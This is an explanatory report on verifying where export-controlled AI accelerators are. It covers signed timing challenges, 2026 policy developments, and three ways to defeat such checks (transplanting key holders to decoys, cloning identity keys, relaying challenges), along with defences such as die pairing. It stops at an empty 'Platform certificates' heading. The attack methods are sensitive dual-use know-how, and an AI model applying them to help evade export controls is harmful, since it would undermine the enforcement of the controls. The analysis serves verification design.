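# Transplanting, cloning and relaying: three ways to separate an AI chip's identity from its compute

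## How a tracked chip proves its identity and its distance

Location verification is a family of methods for checking remotely where an AI chip is. Here "chip" means an accelerator, a processor such as a data-centre GPU built for training and running AI models, together with its board and memory. The United States restricts exports of the most capable accelerators, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the restrictions, has few ways to track them after the first sale. Distributors and resellers can pass them through several countries, and smugglers can forge paperwork and labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarises the allegation that the men staged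 non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on them, in place of machines that had already gone to China.

Satellite positioning is not a reliable way to locate a chip, because GPS signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre and researchers have built equipment that fakes them for about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 survey of the options by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore favours methods that time a message. Nearly all of these methods combine a cryptographic signature, which shows which device is replying, with a measurement of the reply's delay, which limits how far away that device can be.

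### One check from start to finish

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each accelerator an identity key, a secret number unique to that device, and stores it in a component that should never release it, called the key holder. The key holder may be the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, or a separate part. The identity key has a matching public number that anyone may know. It can be used to check signatures made with the secret number, but not feasibly to work out the secret number itself. The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a short file that contains the device's public number and the manufacturer's own signature. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the accelerator (a regulator, the manufacturer or an auditor), needs to trust only the manufacturer's signing key to recognise every genuine device.

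A certificate shows that a device is genuine but not where it should be. For that, the verifier needs a registry that records which identity goes with which accelerator, owner and approved site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry, but concede that covering re-exports from third countries would take foreign cooperation that may not be available everywhere. Gaps in the registry weaken the check, because a verifier cannot tell that an accelerator is in the wrong place without knowing where it belongs.

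Once the owner has installed the accelerator and connected it to a network, a landmark (a trusted server at a known place) can test it. The landmark generates a fresh random number, called a challenge, notes the time on its own clock and sends the challenge out. The challenge crosses the internet and the data centre's network, then passes through the host (the server that contains the accelerator) to the key holder, which signs it with the identity key and sends it back. The time between the landmark sending the challenge and receiving the signed reply is the round-trip time.

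Much of this exchange's security depends on two details. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise the owner could record one valid reply and replay it for years from a different machine. The landmark should also time the round trip itself, because timing a one-way trip would require comparing its clock with one in the data centre, which the owner could tamper with.

Besides a random number, modern accelerators can sign an attestation, which is a statement about the device's identity and the state of its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. Nvidia's launch post for Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, describes a working example. An agent program on the host collects measurements from the GPU, and certificates on the GPU that trace back to Nvidia authenticate them. The agent sends this evidence to a remote service, which returns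 a pass or a fail after comparing it with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The check runs daily or on request.

None of those attestation steps measures how long the chip takes to reply, so a GPU on any continent could pass them. A fast reply without a signature doesn't identify the chip, since any nearby computer could have sent it. The chip must therefore sign the landmark's challenge with its certified key, and the landmark must time that signed reply.

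The verifier then checks that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature matches this particular challenge, that the registry lists the identity at an approved site, and that the reply came back quickly enough for that site. A wrong signature is strong evidence of trouble. Slow replies and silence are harder to interpret, because congestion, a dead network card and a smuggled accelerator can all cause them. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect a diversion in transit, because an accelerator in a shipping crate doesn't reply either. They would use timing as a first line of detection, followed by video or on-site inspection when something looks odd.

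### The distance bound

The arithmetic is short. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the farthest the signer can be from the landmark is

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides the round-trip time by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200 km per millisecond. A round-trip time of 20 ms leaves 10 ms for each direction, so *d* = 200 × 10 = 2,000 km. In a vacuum, light travels at about 300 km per millisecond, so the same 20 ms gives 3,000 km.

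The signal speed the verifier should assume depends on what links the opponent might have. Ordinary internet traffic runs through fibre and cannot travel faster than light does in fibre. Radio and satellite links can, because radio waves in air or space travel at very nearly the vacuum speed of light, so only a bound based on the vacuum speed is physically unbreakable. Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests an accelerator that should be in Malaysia, and the reply takes 20 ms. The accelerator must be within about 2,000 km at the fibre speed, or 3,000 km at the vacuum speed. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the verifier can rule it out only by assuming that the signal travelled through fibre.

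The stricter limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, can reject honest accelerators. To check that an accelerator is within 1,000 km of a landmark, a verifier can accept replies that take up to 10 ms if it assumes the speed of light in fibre, but only up to about 6.7 ms if it assumes the vacuum speed. An honest accelerator 800 km away on a perfectly straight fibre needs at least 8 ms to reply, so it passes under the first limit and fails under the second. After some experiments with real internet delays, IAPS estimated that the rate of such wrongful failures under the vacuum limit is perhaps more than half.

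Cables also don't run in straight lines. The IAPS paper traces a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covers 11,050 km, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. At fibre speed, the round trip along that route alone takes about 110 ms, so the formula gives a distance of 11,050 km. Signing takes time as well, and each millisecond the key holder spends on it adds 100 km to the fibre bound.

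The result is therefore an upper limit on distance, not a position. A reply in 20 ms is compatible with an accelerator 2,000 km away on an ideal line, one 900 km away on a roundabout route, or one in the next room whose owner holds every message back for 19 ms. The formula only places the signer somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. A second landmark adds a second circle, and the signer must lie where the two overlap. More landmarks shrink the overlap further. Extra delay, accidental or deliberate, only makes the circles bigger, so the signer's real location never falls outside them if *v* is a true maximum.

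*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a short round-trip time places a machine near the landmark, but a long one is no evidence that the machine is outside a forbidden region, because the host can add delay. A slow reply to a landmark in Shanghai therefore can't show that an accelerator is outside China. The verifier needs a quick reply to a landmark far enough from China that the whole circle of possible locations lies outside it.

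With good coverage the circles can be fairly small. In the same paper, 167 landmarks placed an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU, within 270 km of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 km. Both results assume a cooperative host. Some borders require more precision. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which is one millisecond of round-trip time in fibre. IAPS therefore separates the problem of locating any accelerator anywhere from the narrower one of showing that it is outside a restricted country, and considers only the second ready for early use.

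Landmarks near the approved sites matter more than clever algorithms, and they are not very expensive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The 2024 IAPS paper's estimate was lower, at less than $1 million for set-up and several years of running costs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the server estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. It also describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 accelerator that used rented Google servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier need not build the network from scratch.

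### The assumed opponent

The schemes assume that the opponent is the accelerator's owner, whom most computer security is meant to protect. This opponent controls the building, and so can open a server, take parts out, ship them abroad and choose what a visitor sees. The opponent also controls the network, and can delay, drop, copy or forward any message, including a challenge. Every challenge passes through the host's operating system and drivers, which the opponent can rewrite.

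The attestation features now on the market were designed for a different threat. Nvidia built them for confidential computing, which lets customers who rent a GPU in someone else's data centre check that it is genuine and keep their data private. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, cite Nvidia's white paper to show that this protection is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. The owner of a smuggled accelerator has physical access to it for as long as it works.

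How much an opponent will spend also matters, and IAPS borrows a scale with three levels. Minimally adversarial owners, such as US technology companies, spend little on cheating and fear being caught. Covertly adversarial owners, such as shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners, such as a hostile state's intelligence agency, have large budgets and do not mind if the verifier finds out. Most of the research on timing methods comes from cloud storage, where the worry was that a provider would quietly move customers' data abroad to save money. Such a provider is minimally adversarial, so methods that perform well in the cloud literature have not yet been tested against accelerator smugglers.

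The opponent cannot produce a valid signature on a fresh challenge without the identity key, and it cannot send a signal faster than light. But it can run private fibre with few detours and so reply sooner than a verifier used to ordinary internet delays would expect. This exploits the timing slack, which is the gap between the slowest reply the verifier accepts and the fastest honest one. The schemes also assume that the opponent cannot alter the registry or take over a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald treat the landmark as a weak point, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements directly.

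Even if the landmarks and signatures are sound, a passing check shows only that something able to use the identity key replied from within the circle. The verifier infers that the compute die is there too. An opponent can make that inference false by moving the component that holds the key to other equipment at the approved site (transplanting), copying the key into another device (cloning) or forwarding the challenge to a genuine accelerator elsewhere (relaying).

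### Deployment in December 2026

Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to such a scheme in commercial use. In December 2025, before the feature's release, an Nvidia official said that it would estimate a GPU's location from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* stressed at the time that customers could choose whether to install it. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that general release followed in May 2026. Nvidia's launch post explains the attestation at length but not how the service works out a location, so outsiders cannot judge from it how tight the distance bounds are. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100,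 without that cryptographic check.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some cloud providers outside the US that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they must use it to verify which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check customer sites after delivery. Nvidia said the tool currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company did not disclose enforcement procedures or penalties. The agent runs on the customer's host, so a dishonest customer can switch it off or never enrol a machine, but should not be able to forge signed evidence for a GPU whose key it cannot use. The requirement will therefore work best where somebody compares the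 enrolled GPUs with the sales records and asks about the missing ones.

The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He presented Fleet Intelligence to the senators as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

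The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would create a legal duty to verify chips' location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic on-site audits count, so the department could satisfy the law without timing chips' replies.

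People disagree about whether the industry can comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

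As of 4 December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its most likely route is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised language in November that included provisions from the Chip Security Act, and that the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the final text. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described the location requirement as under consideration. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocate of the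 measures, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip bills would pass as high as 65%.

The act would let the government find out where accelerators are but would not give it the power to switch off any found in the wrong place. Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect.

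## What tells the three attacks apart

Because a passed check shows only that something able to use the identity key replied in time, the verifier has to assume three more things before concluding that the accelerator is there:

- The identity key exists in only one device. Cloning breaks this assumption, because nobody can tell a copied key's signatures from the original's.
- That device is still attached to the compute die that the registry lists with it. Transplanting breaks this assumption, because the key holder can go on signing after the owner has connected it to something else.
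- The device that the landmark asked is the device that answered. Relaying breaks this assumption, because a machine at the approved site can pass the challenge on and hand back a reply that it could not have produced itself.

The manufacturer's certificate authenticates the key but does not show that the key is attached to the compute die. Unless the hardware ties the two together, the only link between them is a registry entry.

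A stricter time limit helps against relaying but not against a clone or a transplant at the approved site, because the signing happens there and the reply comes back as fast as an honest one. In a relay, the genuine identity is still attached to the right compute die, but both are somewhere else, and the extra distance adds delay. Relaying works when the circle around the landmark is large enough to include the accelerator's real location, or when the verifier drew the circle too small by assuming that signals travel only as fast as ordinary internet traffic.

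### The attacks side by side

| | Transplanting | Cloning | Relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working keys per diverted accelerator | One | Two or more (one if extraction destroys the original and the owner makes a single copy) | One |
| Where the key signs | In the decoy at the approved site | In the decoy, and possibly in the diverted accelerator too | In the diverted accelerator |
| Can the diverted accelerator still identify itself? | No | Yes, if its own key survived extraction | Yes, and it must do so at every check |
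| Standing network link to the diverted accelerator | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Traces | Marks on the board or package; a key holder with no matching compute die | Marks from extraction; one identity in two places if both copies answer | Added delay; forwarded traffic; identities that fail together |
| Work for each further chip | The whole job again | Extraction again if every chip has its own key; copying is then almost free | Little, once the link exists |

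Whether the owner needs a diverted accelerator to identify itself depends on what the owner wants from it. IAPS lists several motives for faking a location, including hiding smuggling, avoiding a remote shutdown and escaping taxes meant to make owners pay for safety risks. A smuggler who only wants the registry to look clean doesn't need the accelerator to identify itself. An owner whose accelerators need a lease, a short-lived permission to compute, has more to lose from a transplant, because a transplanted accelerator has no key to request a renewal. A relayed one can receive its leases over the same link that carries the challenges. How much the missing key hampers a transplant depends on which part of the hardware enforces the lease.

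The cost of attacking *n* accelerators is roughly *F* + *c* × *n*, where *F* is the one-off cost of setting up and *c* is the cost per chip. Transplanting has mostly per-chip costs, since somebody has to work on every board, while relaying has mostly setup costs. If a tougher casing added $1,000 of labour to each transplant, diverting 200 accelerators that way would cost $200,000 more, but relaying for them would cost the same as before. Cloning can fall anywhere in between. Its *c* is high if extracting each chip's key takes laboratory work, but could be close to zero if a design flaw exposes keys through software.

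### One thousand registered accelerators

Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has 1,000 registered accelerators, and its landmark is across the strait in Singapore. An honest reply takes 3 ms. The owner ships 200 of the accelerators to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, and keeps the other 800 running in Johor. If the owner does nothing else, the registry will show 800 passes and 200 identities that no longer reply. With any of the three attacks, the owner can make the registry show 1,000 passes.

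With transplanting, the owner keeps the 200 key holders and connects them to decoys before shipping the rest. All 1,000 replies arrive in about 3 ms. Johor has 1,000 working keys but only 800 compute dies, and the 200 accelerators in Shenzhen cannot sign anything. More landmarks or more frequent checks would not reveal this, because the verifier receives the same replies as if nothing had moved. Mistakes might reveal it. If the transplant ruined 5% of the key holders, 10 identities would stop replying and the registry would show 990 passes.

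Cloning also gives 1,000 replies in about 3 ms, but there may now be 1,200 working keys: 800 untouched ones, 200 copies in Johor and 200 originals in Shenzhen. A copied key is only a number, so one server could answer for all 200 missing accelerators, whereas the transplanter needs 200 physical parts. The registry shows a contradiction only if an original also contacts the verifier, perhaps because the operator in Shenzhen installs monitoring software. The verifier could then challenge both addresses simultaneously from landmarks near each. Quick replies from two circles that don't overlap would prove that the key exists twice, since one key cannot be close to both landmarks. The owner can avoid this test by keeping the originals offline.

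With relaying, the 200 accelerators in Shenzhen produce their own signatures. The detour from Johor adds at least 26 ms to the round trip, so their replies take about 29 ms. A verifier with a 10 ms limit would record 800 passes and 200 late replies. A verifier with a 30 ms limit, chosen to avoid failing honest sites with congested lines, would record 1,000 passes, but the delays would fall into two groups, near 3 ms and 29 ms. The owner could hide the gap by delaying the 800 honest replies by 26 ms each, but a verifier with older measurements would then notice that the whole site had slowed down. A link failure could also expose the attack, because 200 identities would stop replying together while the other 800 continued.

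### Replayed replies, copied labels and silence

Replaying an old reply is a much weaker attack than relaying, because a fresh challenge defeats it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits that stop a chip working unless it keeps receiving new licences. By its calculation, with 128-bit random numbers and 36 trillion earlier licences, there is a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new number matches an old one, which would let an old licence be replayed.

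Freshness does not stop transplanting, cloning or relaying, because in all three a live key signs the current number. The same problem occurs outside chip tracking. In slides for a hackathon of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Sardar (2026) lists seven kinds of data that could tie a server's attestation to an encrypted connection. Several include a random number the client has just chosen, but Sardar marks all the example implementations as vulnerable to relay attacks.

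Replay becomes possible again if the verifier has only a few questions to ask. Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by small manufacturing differences, which requires the verifier to record each chip's correct answers before sale. If each chip had only one answer, the owner could store it, move the GPU and keep sending the stored answer. Each of their requests therefore includes a seed, a number that changes the expected answer. There must be too many possible seeds for the owner to collect all the answers in advance.

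Copying a printed serial number is not cloning, because it doesn't let the copier sign a challenge. The serial number and certificate are public, so anyone can reproduce them. A copied number can fool an inspector who checks only the label. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could strip the identifier from one chip and fix it to another, or submit a replica with the right identifier. They suggest screening by serial number, then confirming the result with a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. That would expose an ordinary replica, but a decoy with a transplanted key holder and the matching label could pass both tests.

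A silent accelerator is more suspicious if accelerators rarely break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the site in Johor would lose four or five accelerators a year, and 200 silent identities would equal more than 40 years of ordinary failures. Somebody who diverted two or three a year and reported them as broken would be much harder to notice, and would not need to attack the key. The figure counts only replaced hardware, so power cuts, network faults and maintenance would make more accelerators go silent for innocent reasons.

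A verifier who punishes every missed reply will mostly punish honest owners. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package and timing its replies through a base station at the approved site. The paper sets the time limit so that about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. In its simulated data, a rule that locked a chip permanently after its first miss disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 rounds. The paper therefore uses leases, so that an honest chip loses at most one lease period after a miss, and flags a chip only when it misses at least 9 of its last 1,000 rounds. It calculates that if misses are independent, this threshold gives a false alarm in about one in a million windows of 1,000 rounds. The lease also lapses when challenges stop arriving, so a smuggler cannot keep computing just by disconnecting the radio.

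### Attacks in combination

An owner can use one attack to cover another's weakness. Suppose the verifier in the Johor example sets a 10 ms limit, which rules out relaying from Shenzhen. The owner extracts the 200 keys and puts the copies on a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the data centre. A machine at the approved address forwards each challenge there. The detour adds about 3 ms, so the reply arrives after 6 ms and passes. If the verifier cut the limit to 5 ms, the server would have to be within about 200 km of Johor, but the accelerators could stay in Shenzhen.

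Transplanted key holders could sit in the same room in Kuala Lumpur. An owner with several approved sites in range could then keep them all in one hidden place instead of building decoys at each site, but would need a relay link, which could fail or attract attention.

An attacker may be able to answer the two parts of a check from different places. Suppose the verifier sets a strict deadline for a signature and a looser one for work that proves the compute die is present. A cloned key in Malaysia can sign in time while the real accelerator in Shenzhen does the work over a relay. The fingerprint that Tee and Happel tested takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, so a 26 ms detour adds less than 1%. They acknowledge that an adversary could hide the extra delay if the running time varies, or gain time by making the function run faster. Both parts of the check therefore need a deadline tight enough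 to reveal the detour.

Some attacks that look new are relays. Rajaraman and colleagues consider an owner in a restricted country who sets up a false base station that broadcasts the identity of an approved one. The accelerator would include that identity in its signed reply, but the mobile carrier's records would not show the accelerator connected to the approved station. To create the right record, the owner has to forward the traffic through the real base station, which adds the delay of a relay. Rajaraman and colleagues have specified the comparison with the carrier's records but have not yet simulated it.

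### How published threat lists divide the problem

Papers on AI governance often treat one of the three attacks as the whole problem and base their recommendations on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus on cloning. They call extraction of the private key the main security issue, because another chip could then pass as the original. One remedy they describe is a casing around both the accelerator and a separate security processor, which would make the accelerator destroy itself if someone tampered with it. If it worked, the casing would also protect against transplanting, because an owner could not remove the processor and use it elsewhere, but it would not protect against relaying.

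*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats to location checks into manipulated response times, interference with landmarks and tampering with chips. Under tampering, they describe an owner who reads a key and loads it into a second chip, and they conclude that location checks require keys that owners cannot read. Unreadable keys are necessary, but they don't stop transplanting or relaying, because neither attack requires reading the key. Relaying falls partly under manipulated response times, which covers private fibre and satellite links that make a chip seem closer than it is. They propose having many landmarks take many measurements, which makes it difficult to fake one location consistently over a distance. This does not help detect a cloned key at the approved site.

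Tee and Happel start with a decoy that answers while the real GPU is elsewhere. Transplanting and cloning both produce such a decoy, but Tee and Happel discuss only extracted keys as the cause. Their fingerprint comes from the circuits that do the calculations, so it could in principle also expose a transplanted component that holds the key.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by contrast, looks mainly at timing. It rates the method as harder to fool than GPS because an adversary would have to relay signals at the speed of light. That is too optimistic, because a relay only has to fit inside the timing slack, and someone with a cloned or transplanted key at the site doesn't need to relay at all. The paper covers chip identities separately, under registries, and neither discussion addresses whether the identity and the compute die are still together.

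Avellar and Grunewald's list of ways to evade a timing check has the same gap. It includes deliberately slow replies, fast private links and compromised landmarks. The central registry they propose, together with extra landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, would make a long relay harder, but a copied or transplanted key at the registered address would still pass. Their implementation steps call for secure storage of each chip's key, but they don't connect a failure of that storage with a false location.

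Rajaraman and colleagues examine replay and forgery, false base stations and relays over fibre. They leave out cloning and transplanting because they assume that nobody can tamper with the accelerator's package, which contains the radio, the key and the circuit that enforces the lease. They put these parts together to counter relaying, since any connection between the radio and the key that an owner could lengthen would add to the timing slack. This also makes transplanting harder. Their simulations test the radio timing but not whether the package would withstand an owner who is free to open it.

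## Transplanting: moving the key holder to a decoy

Transplanting works only if the owner can separate the key holder from the compute die without ruining it, and if the accelerator can still compute with no key holder or with a substitute.

A designer can prevent transplanting by making either the key holder or the accelerator stop working when the two are separated. If the key holder stops working, it no longer replies to the verifier, who notices. If only the accelerator stops working, the owner can still fool the verifier, but the accelerator is not worth smuggling.

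### Separating the key holder from the compute die

The difficulty of moving a key holder depends on where it is. A removable module is easy to move, a separate chip on the accelerator's board takes skilled work, and a chip sealed in the same package as the compute die takes much more. A key holder built into the compute die cannot be moved without the die. The location varies by product. On Nvidia's H100, for example, the start-up checks begin in an external security chip on boards that have one and continue in controllers on the die, according to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The chip that starts these checks may not be the one that holds the identity key.

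In *SoK*, a 2025 USENIX Security review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor explain that separate chips are so exposed because the parts and wires on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than the features inside a chip. The tools for working on boards are therefore cheaper and easier to get. An attacker can move the key holder by working only on the board, whereas reading the key out of a well-made key holder would require attacking the inside of a chip.

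When Microsoft designed the Xbox One console, it treated every exposed connection on the board as open to attack but did not worry about attacks on the silicon, because those would cost more than several video games. An accelerator is worth far more than that, so its designer has to consider both kinds of attack, although the owner will still choose the cheaper kind.

The surest way to prevent separation is to build the key holder into the compute die. If it has to be a separate part, the designer can enclose both parts in a tamper-detecting casing like the one Scher and Thiergart describe, which is similar to those on IBM's older security modules. The key holder could also measure the electrical properties of the board around it and stop signing if they change. Harrison and colleagues list many proposals of this kind but find little evidence of how well they work. Most researchers choose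 the attacks they test their own defences against, and nobody has studied thoroughly how much the readings vary with the environment and from board to board. A designer therefore can't yet tell how often a key holder would stop signing when nobody had tampered with it, or how closely a decoy would have to resemble the original board.

Occasional inspection doesn't solve this, because photographs and X-rays show the board only as it was when they were taken, and the owner can alter it between inspections.

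### Running the accelerator without its key holder

If the key holder only signs replies, the compute die works without it, so an owner who moves the key holder to a decoy gets both a clean record and a working accelerator. The designer can prevent this by keeping the die's calculating circuits switched off until the die confirms that its own key holder is present. This test has to run in the die rather than in the driver, because the owner can rewrite the driver. The die must also accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, or the owner could load a version without the test.

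A poor test would accept a substitute for the key holder, such as a recording. The original Xbox sent a secret decryption key across the board unencrypted each time it started, because Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to record. Hackers recorded the key and published it. Microsoft changed the key, but the new one crossed the board in the same way, so anyone could record it too. If an accelerator's die started whenever it received a fixed secret from the key holder, a recording of that secret would permanently replace the key holder. The die should instead send a fresh random number at each start and check the signature on it, as the landmark does.

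Another substitute is a key holder from a different accelerator. A die that accepts any key holder with a valid manufacturer's certificate would accept one from a scrapped board. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to permanently record one particular key holder's public number in each die.

A lease can create the same dependence more slowly if the die itself enforces the lease and only the die's own key holder can sign the request for the next one.

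### What the decoy has to supply

To answer challenges, the key holder needs the decoy to provide power, usually a clock signal, and a path for receiving challenges and returning signatures. If the key holder requires certain messages from the compute die at start-up, the decoy must produce them. If the reply includes an attestation, the decoy must also supply the firmware measurements that the verifier expects. The decoy doesn't have to do the accelerator's calculations or contain its memory, so it can cost far less than the accelerator.

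The messages are easy to imitate if the key holder does not authenticate their source. The trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in many servers and laptops, has this weakness. A TPM signs statements about the software its computer has loaded, but relies on the computer's start-up code to report what that software is. Harrison and colleagues describe an attack in which someone with access to the board restarts the TPM without restarting the processor and gives it false measurements, which deceive a remote verifier. They trace the problem to the TPM's failure to authenticate the device that initialises it. A key holder with the same flaw would sign whatever a decoy reported.

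A decoy costs more to build if it must pass an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically probe equipment to confirm that it is operational and check labels for signs of tampering. A decoy with lights, fans and a working key holder might look operational, so the inspector would need to see it do work that requires a working compute die.

### Why the usual checks pass

A transplanted key holder has a genuine certificate and makes valid signatures on fresh challenges. A search for duplicate keys finds only one copy of its key, in use at one address, which the registry lists as the approved site. As in the Johor example, its replies also arrive as quickly as those from an intact chip at that site.

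Tamper-resistant storage may even make transplanting more common. It only stops an owner from reading the key, and an owner who can't copy the key has more reason to move the part that contains it.

Repeating the check does not add evidence. Let *H* be the case where the accelerator is at the site and *T* the case where only its key holder is there. After a pass, the verifier should revise the odds as follows:

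odds of *T* against *H* after the check = odds before × P(pass | *T*) / P(pass | *H*)

The two probabilities are nearly equal, so the fraction is close to 1. A verifier who thought there was a 2% chance of a transplant should still think so after 10,000 passes. The verifier needs a test that a transplanted key holder fails.

### Pairing the key holder with the compute die

The direct defence is pairing, in which the key holder and the compute die authenticate each other so that neither works properly without the other. Harrison and colleagues describe the general method for any two chips on a board. The chips prove their identities with certified keys or a shared secret and then set up an encrypted connection that also reveals any change to the messages.

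For an accelerator, the manufacturer would give the compute die its own key, separate from the identity key, and record each part's public number in the other. At startup, the key holder sends the die a fresh random number, the die signs it, and the key holder checks the signature against the recorded public number. The die then tests the key holder the same way, and the two agree on a temporary key for their connection. While the accelerator runs, they repeat a shorter exchange with the temporary key every few seconds, and the key holder signs a landmark's challenge only if the latest exchange succeeded.

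The two directions of the test do different jobs, and a design may include only one of them.

| Pairing test | Decoy at the approved site | Diverted accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes the verifier's checks | Computes |
| Key holder tests the die | Stops replying | Computes |
| Die tests the key holder | Passes the verifier's checks | Does not start |
| Both | Stops replying | Does not start |

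A regulator who mainly wants to detect diversions needs the key holder to test the die, but making diverted accelerators useless requires the die to test the key holder.

A successful exchange proves that the key holder has just communicated with a circuit that can use that die's key. It does not prove that the die is on the same board, because an owner could carry the pairing messages over a network between a key holder in Johor and a die in Shenzhen. The key holder can prevent this by timing the die's answers. If it allows 1 ms, the distance bound puts the die within 100 km at the speed of light in fibre. If it allows 0.01 ms, the die must be within 1 km, or 1.5 km at the vacuum speed. Such short limits are possible because the parts are centimetres apart and the temporary key makes each answer quick to calculate. The key holder needs its own internal clock, because a decoy that supplied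 a slow one could stretch the time limit, much as attackers slowed the Xbox 360's processor from the board.

Pairing also requires changes to the compute die, unless the die already has a suitable key and firmware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips with better security would take at least two more years to develop and test. Replacing a large share of the world's existing accelerators would then take more than a year.

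### How pairing fails

Most of the board-level failures that Harrison and colleagues review came from missing safeguards or implementation mistakes. The Xbox 360's disc drive is a close parallel to a paired key holder. The console and its drive exchanged anti-piracy data encrypted with a key unique to that console, so a drive from elsewhere should not have worked. But one early drive kept its copy of the key unencrypted in a separate memory chip. Attackers read the key and paired a modified drive with the console. A later drive encrypted the key but had a factory mode that let anyone who activated it reprogram the drive. Pairing is only as secure as the weaker part, so the compute die has to protect its pairing key as carefully as the key holder protects the identity key.

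Pairing can also fail if the key holder accepts any genuine device. To counter the attack on TPMs, Harrison and colleagues suggest that the TPM verify that an authorised device, such as a genuine processor from a trusted manufacturer, is initialising it. This would keep out an improvised decoy, but not one containing another genuine die of the same model, perhaps a faulty one. An owner with many accelerators could supply such a die, so the key holder must recognise one individual die.

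If the parts test each other only at start-up, the owner could separate them afterwards, and the key holder would keep signing for as long as it had power. Repeated tests would catch this, but honest owners' chips could fail them too, because accelerators often stop responding for a while without being broken. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted such errors in the Illinois fleet behind the 0.45% replacement rate. In 895 days, the fleet's 448 Nvidia A100 GPUs had 3,857 errors in which a control processor on the GPU stopped responding properly, or about 3.5 per GPU per year. If the die's half of the pairing ran on that processor, and the key holder erased its key after one missed answer, an honest owner could lose much of a fleet within a year, unless a few bad GPUs caused most of the errors. The newer H100 had three such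 errors among 608 GPUs in 146 days. It would be safer for the key holder to stop signing after a missed answer and resume when the right die answers again.

Repairs create another weakness. When a key holder breaks, somebody may want to replace it instead of scrapping an expensive compute die, so the manufacturer needs a way to pair the die with a new key holder. If a repair shop can do this without the manufacturer, a smuggler can too. Harrison and colleagues note that smartphone makers have tried to authenticate replacement parts and that right-to-repair laws have stopped them. An accelerator maker could still allow repairs if each new pairing required its own signature and updated the registry entry at the same time.

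### Platform certificates

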